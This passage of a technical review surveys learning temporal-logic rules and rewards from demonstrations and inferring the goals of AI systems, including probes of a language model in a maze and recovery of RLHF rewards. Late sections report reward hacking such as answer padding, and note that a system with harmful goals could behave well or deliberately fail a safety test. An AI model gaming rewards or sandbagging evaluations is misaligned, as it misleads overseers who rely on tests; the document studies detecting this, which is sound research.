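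Unlike most work on learning formulas, this study included IRL baselines, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, which divide behaviour into stages but are not Bayesian. ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every training environment. Its worst rate in the red, blue and green task was 32.5%, which Cho and colleagues report as 50.4% lower than the best baseline's. In new environments, every baseline violated the true rule on more than 85.9% of runs, except Hier-AIRL in the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. ILCL violated the rule on 63.3% of runs with pegs in new holes, though mostly by small margins.

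The comparison favours ILCL because ILCL was given the task's reward, while the IRL methods had to learn theirs. Cho and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the IRL methods extra features related to the reward. A fairer test of formulas against rewards would give Bayesian IRL the task reward and the automaton's memory, so that it had to infer only the penalty for breaking the rule.

### Corrupted records and direct questions

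An observer's record may contain errors even if the agent made none. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) assumes that a faulty sensor has changed at most k facts in each record. For every record, it lists all versions that differ by up to k facts, then looks for a short formula that fits at least one version of most records. These lists grow quickly as k increases. A record of ten steps with three facts per step has 31 possible versions for k = 1 and nearly 32,000 for k = 4.

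None of the ten formulas the new method learned was equivalent to the true rule. In one example, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four tests, the method instead learned that the air conditioning runs only when the room is occupied, which reverses the implication and leaves out the heat. On six other rules, Fahim and colleagues say the method recovered part of the temporal structure in five, but two of the six learned formulas contain no temporal operator. The new method's formulas were usually closer to the true rule than those of Flie, an earlier method that tolerates wrongly labelled records but not errors within them, but it was slower, taking up to 73 seconds where a modified Flie took less than one.

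Asking questions works much better, at least when the answers are reliable. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) keep every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the answers so far. Their program picks two of these formulas, constructs a sequence of events that satisfies only one of them, and asks a teacher whether that sequence is acceptable, so either answer eliminates at least one formula. To distinguish "don't open the door until you have the key" from "eventually fetch the key", it could show an agent that opens the door and then fetches the key.

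In tests on 36 target formulas, including the door-and-key rule, the learning program always found the target or an equivalent formula if it kept asking until no distinguishable alternative was left. Beyond ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more answers when it could show any sequence of events, and 2.5 when it could show only sequences possible in a given environment. However, the teacher was also a program and never misjudged which sequences were acceptable. The teacher could also give hints about what was wrong with a sequence. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%, but when the learner used wrong hints to exclude formulas, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%.

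Formulas can be ambiguous in much the same way as rewards. In a taxi task, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" are different formulas, but every possible trip satisfies both or neither, so asking about possible trips can't distinguish them. If the door in our example were locked, an observer couldn't tell whether the agent cared about fetching the key first or just needed it to open the door. Watching the agent in a building with an unlocked door would settle the question, much as a second environment can distinguish two reward functions.

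### The price of using formulas

The number of possible formulas grows very quickly. Even with a fixed template and a single sequence of subtasks, the first test by Shah and colleagues had 2^5 × 2^4 × 4! = 12,288 candidates, and a table setting with eight pieces and one obstacle has more than 20 million. Roy and Huang's program, which has no template, generated up to 5.1 million formulas for its largest targets with a vocabulary of only three events. Allowing formulas one symbol longer produced 31.4 million and used 3.4 GB of memory. The size of the automaton can also grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

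*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) avoids this translation by learning the automaton directly. The program starts from the observed sequences and merges states that seem to have similar futures. On the charging task, it took less than 0.01 seconds for five demonstrations, compared with 95 seconds for the formula search. But it also learned that the robot must go to the charger immediately after drying, because all the demonstrations that visited a drying tile happened to do so. When it merged states more aggressively, it lost the safety rules and required only that the robot reach a charger. Watanabe and colleagues therefore let the designer supply safety rules that the learned automaton can't violate.

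Every method that learns a formula also depends on a vocabulary. Shah and colleagues assume that the observer already has a test for each relevant fact, such as whether the demonstrator's wrist is too close to the centrepiece. ILCL can learn the distance that counts as "too close", but someone still has to choose what to measure. If nobody has defined "wet", no formula can include it. Bayesian IRL with a separate reward for every state needs no such definitions, but it can't apply what it learns about one wet room to another.

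A bare formula also treats all violations alike. It can't express that a splash is better than a soaking, or that saving ten minutes might be worth wet feet. Some methods add a second quantity to express this. Watanabe and colleagues' automaton gives each transition a probability, which they interpret as the demonstrator's preference. In one task, an underwater robot has to visit a shipwreck and a school of moving fish. The planner found six trade-offs between energy and preference, all of which guaranteed that the robot would complete the task.

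Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator minimises a cost while obeying a formula, and learn both. The agent's efficiency is then evidence about the rule. In the hall, an agent that only had to open the door could do so in one step. If it takes three steps to fetch the key first, "eventually open the door" is too weak an explanation unless the observer believes the agent is very wasteful. The program proposes a formula, searches for a path that satisfies it, and rejects the formula if it finds one with a lower cost than the demonstration by more than an allowed margin. This is close to plan recognition as planning, and it has the same trouble with an agent that plans badly, because the margin has to cover the worst demonstration used as evidence. Chou and colleagues argue that IRL works poorly on tasks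 with many stages, but their experiments compared their method with another method for learning formulas rather than with IRL.

### Reward machines and rewards written as code

A reward machine changes state as events occur, like the automaton above, but also gives a numerical reward on each transition. The machine for our example might give 1 for opening the door after fetching the key and −0.3 for the first visit to the wet room. An agent could then decide that a shortcut through the wet room was worth taking, which the formula never allows.

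*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* searches for a probable one of these machines by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse candidates less often as it proceeds. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, a designer supplies the machine's structure, and Bayesian inference fills in some of the numbers. This suits an observer who knows the stages of a task but not how much the agent values them. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) addresses the harder problem of recovering the machine itself.

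Another option is to write the reward as a computer program. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model examples of expert and random behaviour and asks it for Python functions that score the expert's states higher. The method keeps the best functions, and the model revises them after seeing the states they scored wrongly. In some experiments, a reinforcement learner also trains on the current best function, and its behaviour supplies new examples of what the reward shouldn't favour.

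Sapora and colleagues compared GRACE with GAIL, an imitation method that trains a neural network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. On a set of simple grid-world tasks learned together, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 31% for GAIL and 95% for agents trained on the true reward. GRACE used 8 expert demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. On a new task that involved opening a matching door, GRACE's reward led to 35% success, compared with 79% for the true reward. On a simulated humanoid robot with many joints, GAIL did better when it had 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the language model has trouble reading the long lists of numbers involved.

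People can read and check a reward written as code, but GRACE returns one program without a posterior, so they can't see which other programs fit nearly as well. The programs also take only the current state as input. If that state is just the agent's location, no such program can check whether the agent fetched the key before it opened the door.

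## Have these methods revealed the goals of AI systems?

Researchers have used IRL to recover rewards from trained language models, but in the clearest cases they had chosen those rewards themselves and knew what to look for. These studies address which goal a system pursues, not whether describing it as pursuing a goal is useful at all. Bayesian IRL assumes that it is. For example, given a falling stone and three landing places as its candidate goals, the method would assign a probability to each.

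### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used Bayes' rule to answer that separate question. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes explaining a system by its physical workings from explaining it by its beliefs and desires. A device, in their terms, is a system best described by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is one best described by a goal that its outputs serve. With equal priors,

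P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description is Bayesian IRL with four candidate goals and a simpler model of mistakes, in which the triangle takes a best step with probability 1 − ε and the observer averages over every ε from 0 to 1. In the device description, the triangle reacts only to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, and the observer averages over all the ways it could react.

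| Behaviour | Favoured description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The random walk shows that the comparison can make the observer confident in a description that fits poorly. Assigning each move a probability of 1/4 would give the 100 moves a log-probability of −139, which is higher than under either the device description (−142) or the agent description (−144). The observer is 92% sure that the triangle is a device only because the agent description fits even worse.

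The result can also depend on the behavioural model. In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then changes course for another. The odds favour a device by about a trillion to 1 under a model in which agents can't change their goals, but favour an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 under one in which they can. An observer with the wrong model of agents could therefore conclude that a system has no goal when its goal has changed.

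The label also does not describe what happens inside the system. Orseau and colleagues point out that the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A score can replace the choice between two labels. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum-entropy goal-directedness as the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a goal:

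score = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n))].

Here π_β is the softmax policy for the goal, calculated with soft Q-values, and n is the number of actions. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and the expectation is over its actual behaviour.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting softmax predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

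MacDermott and colleagues tested an agent in a windy grid beside a cliff and found that its goal-directedness score fell towards zero as they made its actions more random. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for the true reward fell, because a bigger target is easier to reach by luck. But the score stayed high when the program could search for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted this better. An agent can therefore score high on goal-directedness even when the method identifies the wrong goal.

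The goal-directedness score depends on which goals the observer considers. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful. The observer has to choose outcomes in the world instead, and may leave out the one the model is pursuing.

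### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The model saw a whole grid as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square. It made ten runs on each of 300 random grids. On average, 97% of its steps were optimal on 7×7 grids and 79% on 15×15 grids. Every step was optimal in grids without obstacles, but only 67% were in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

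If β were fitted to these runs under a Boltzmann model, the agent would probably look reliable in open grids and unreliable in mazes, although its instructions were the same. The fitted β would depend on both the difficulty of the task and how firmly the agent pursued the goal.

The model sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, one of two equally short paths had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key.

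An observer who saw only these moves might infer that the model values keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the instructions. The observer can't be sure from the actions alone whether the association is a second goal or a habit.

They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict what was in each square of the grid. It was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the goal and the agent within two squares of their true positions, but it often missed walls. The probe's predictions form a decoded map, which is an estimate of how the model represents the grid.

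About 58% of the model's suboptimal steps were optimal on the decoded map, so many of its errors may come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches could be due to chance, since even a wrong map makes one or two of the four moves optimal in most squares. Across all steps, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the true grid, so the decoded map explained the model's moves slightly worse. When the observer allowed for several possible positions of the goal and the agent, the decoded maps explained the moves better than the true grid did.

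### Knowing the right move and making another

An overlapping team returned to the same model in October 2026. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used a single 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door, and recorded 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation with probes, and its values with a one-step form of IRL:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β g(s′)),

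where s′ is the state that action a leads to and g is its inferred value. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best action under the decoded beliefs, minus that of the action the model took. If going up has an expected value of 1.2 and the model goes left, which is worth 0.9, the gap is 0.3.

The model's actions were more consistent with its decoded beliefs when it could reason before answering, with the average gap falling from 0.47 to 0.27. However, the probes located the agent less precisely after the model had reasoned, finding its exact square 13% of the time, down from 35%.

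The study's weak point is its value function. On states it hadn't been fitted to, it predicted 29% of actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Part of the measured gap may therefore be a failure of IRL rather than of the model. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the fall in the gap could partly reflect a change in the inferred values.

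Other evidence for the gap doesn't depend on IRL. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. An observer who saw only the moves couldn't tell whether the cause was a random slip or a false belief about the wall. The reports count against a false belief, though they don't prove that the model used the information when it moved.

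The model's reasoning text had a large effect on its choice. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 60–67% to the action from that other decision and only 13–17% to its original action. Editing the model's internal activations had much less effect. Pushing them towards a chosen action produced that action 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push of the same size. So even when a probe can read information from a model's activations, that information may not control what the model does.

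### Recovering the rewards used in training

Language models offer a rare chance to check IRL, because researchers can choose the training reward and then see whether IRL finds it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model learns to give responses that score highly with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. A penalty keeps it close to the original model. The best balance between the two is

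P(response | prompt) ∝ P₀(response | prompt) × exp(β R(prompt, response)),

where P₀ is the model before RLHF, and a weaker penalty means a higher β. Here the Boltzmann form isn't a theory of mistakes. It is the exact solution to the training problem, provided training reaches it. If one response rises from 2% to 10% and another falls from 2% to 1%, their values of βR differ by log(5/0.5), or 2.3.

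Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) built on this formula in *IR³*. They mixed one response from the trained model with several from the original, and trained a network to pick out the trained model's. The network's score estimates the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Its correlation with the true reward was at least 0.89 in every set-up. New models trained on the recovered reward had win rates within two percentage points of 50% against the originals.

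Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same model, and say that their method doesn't need to recover the exact one. They also broke the recovered reward into features to find reward hacking, such as padding an answer because the reward model favours length. The features they flagged identified hacked responses with over 90% precision. But they needed known examples of hacked responses to choose those features, so the method is better at explaining a suspected problem than at finding one nobody has noticed.

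In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones. The recovered rewards classified new sentences as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy. However, the examples were already sorted by toxicity, so this is close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier.

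They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. The larger model's match is weak evidence, because even the original reward had barely changed its behaviour. Many different rewards also fitted about equally well, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text.

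*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied Bayesian IRL to the same kind of problem. The reward is a weighted sum of text features, with a Gaussian prior on the weights. The likelihood is a Boltzmann choice between two responses, in which the trained model's response is usually the better one. The average reward ranked pairs correctly 75% of the time for a one-billion-parameter model and 77% for an eight-billion-parameter model. On a separate test of helpfulness, both figures were about 73%.

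The posterior was useful in ways a single estimate wouldn't have been. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the posterior's uncertainty separated the affected outputs from clean ones well (0.86–0.88, where guessing scores 0.5). An ordinary toxicity score did barely better than guessing.

They split the data into five rounds and trained new models on the average reward after each. A model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on later rewards wrote fluent text and were about as non-toxic as those trained on the true reward. But pairwise accuracy was about 75% both after five rounds and in a separate single-round test, so it was of little use on its own for detecting that a reward was unsafe to train on.

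Most IRL in this field infers what people want so that a model can learn to provide it, rather than inferring the model's own goals. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), for example, emphasises the need to build reward models from human data.

### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for a system that always takes the action it expects to be best and correctly predicts the effect of every decision in its training environment. In the proof, the observer sees the system's decisions, their outcomes and the rewards.

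Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, two fifths of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A helps all of them and B helps half. Each treatment helps a third of the other patients. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug gives everyone healthy blood pressure.

The training data doesn't show how the patients who used to have poor blood pressure will respond. The AI might expect A to help 80% of all patients and B to help 20%, or it might expect A to help 40% and B to help 80%. Both expectations fit everything it did and saw in training, but they lead to opposite decisions.

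The observer can sometimes rule out a choice. Suppose the same success rates held, but a fraction p of the training patients had healthy blood pressure. In the worst case for A, A helps none of the other patients and B helps all of them. A is still better if p > p/2 + (1 − p), which means p > 2/3, and the observer can then be certain that the AI won't choose B. Bellot and colleagues give a general condition of this kind, which holds whatever the system's internal design. They also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether a system considers its own decisions fair or harmful.

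Here the observer doesn't know what the system believes about situations it hasn't met. This differs from partial identifiability, where the observer doesn't know the reward. Bayesian IRL normally avoids the problem of unknown beliefs by assuming that the agent and the observer share a correct model of the environment.

### What carries over to language models

The assumption that the observer knows how actions change the state holds in the grid worlds, and it is easy to meet for single replies. Bou and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply as one action that ends the task. When an agent searches the web or works with people for several hours, the observer has no comparable list of states and transitions.

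The assumption that the policy doesn't change is also easier to defend in the laboratory. The model's weights stay fixed, and Okcu and colleagues showed it only the current grid and whether it held the key, so it had no record of past moves to react to. In ordinary use, a model reads the earlier conversation, so the state would have to include all of it.

The softmax describes RLHF well, but a reasoning agent's choices less well. Arghal and colleagues found that once the model had finished reasoning, it gave its chosen action a probability close to 1. Most of the randomness was in the reasoning. This is closer to SIPS, where the agent plans unpredictably and then follows its plan, though this model made a new plan at every step.

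The assumption of one fixed reward is perhaps the hardest to defend, because a prompt can change what a language model tries to do. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured such changes with a model of polite speech. In this model, a speaker who has to tell someone their opinion of a cake, for example, chooses among eight phrases such as "not amazing". The probability of each phrase is a softmax over a weighted sum of three aims: being informative, being kind, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

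Researchers used Bayesian inference to estimate the weights for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When a prompt told a model to be informative or kind, the inferred weights moved in the expected direction, and more sharply than they do for people given the same instructions. Pooling conversations with different prompts would give average weights that might not describe any of the conversations.

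### Is behaviour enough?

The main argument against relying on behaviour is that the same actions can have very different causes. A model may fail to solve a maze because the maze is too hard or because the model isn't pursuing the goal. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with harmful goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves those goals. If it behaves well in every situation the observer can arrange, more demonstrations won't reveal its harmful goals. The planner-reward argument also applies, since behaviour alone can't separate a system's goals from its way of pursuing them.

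The argument for behavioural inference is partly practical, because it can be used on models whose parameters researchers can't inspect. Murthy and colleagues studied such commercial models using only multiple-choice answers. They could also test the inferred weights because they knew which aim each prompt had asked for. The fitted model's average squared error on new answers was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, which are an easy baseline to beat.

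Methods that examine a system's internals can't yet replace inference from behaviour. A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and these don't exist for a goal that nobody suspects. Observers can also choose situations in which different goals lead to different actions, as Arghal and colleagues did by removing the door but leaving the key.
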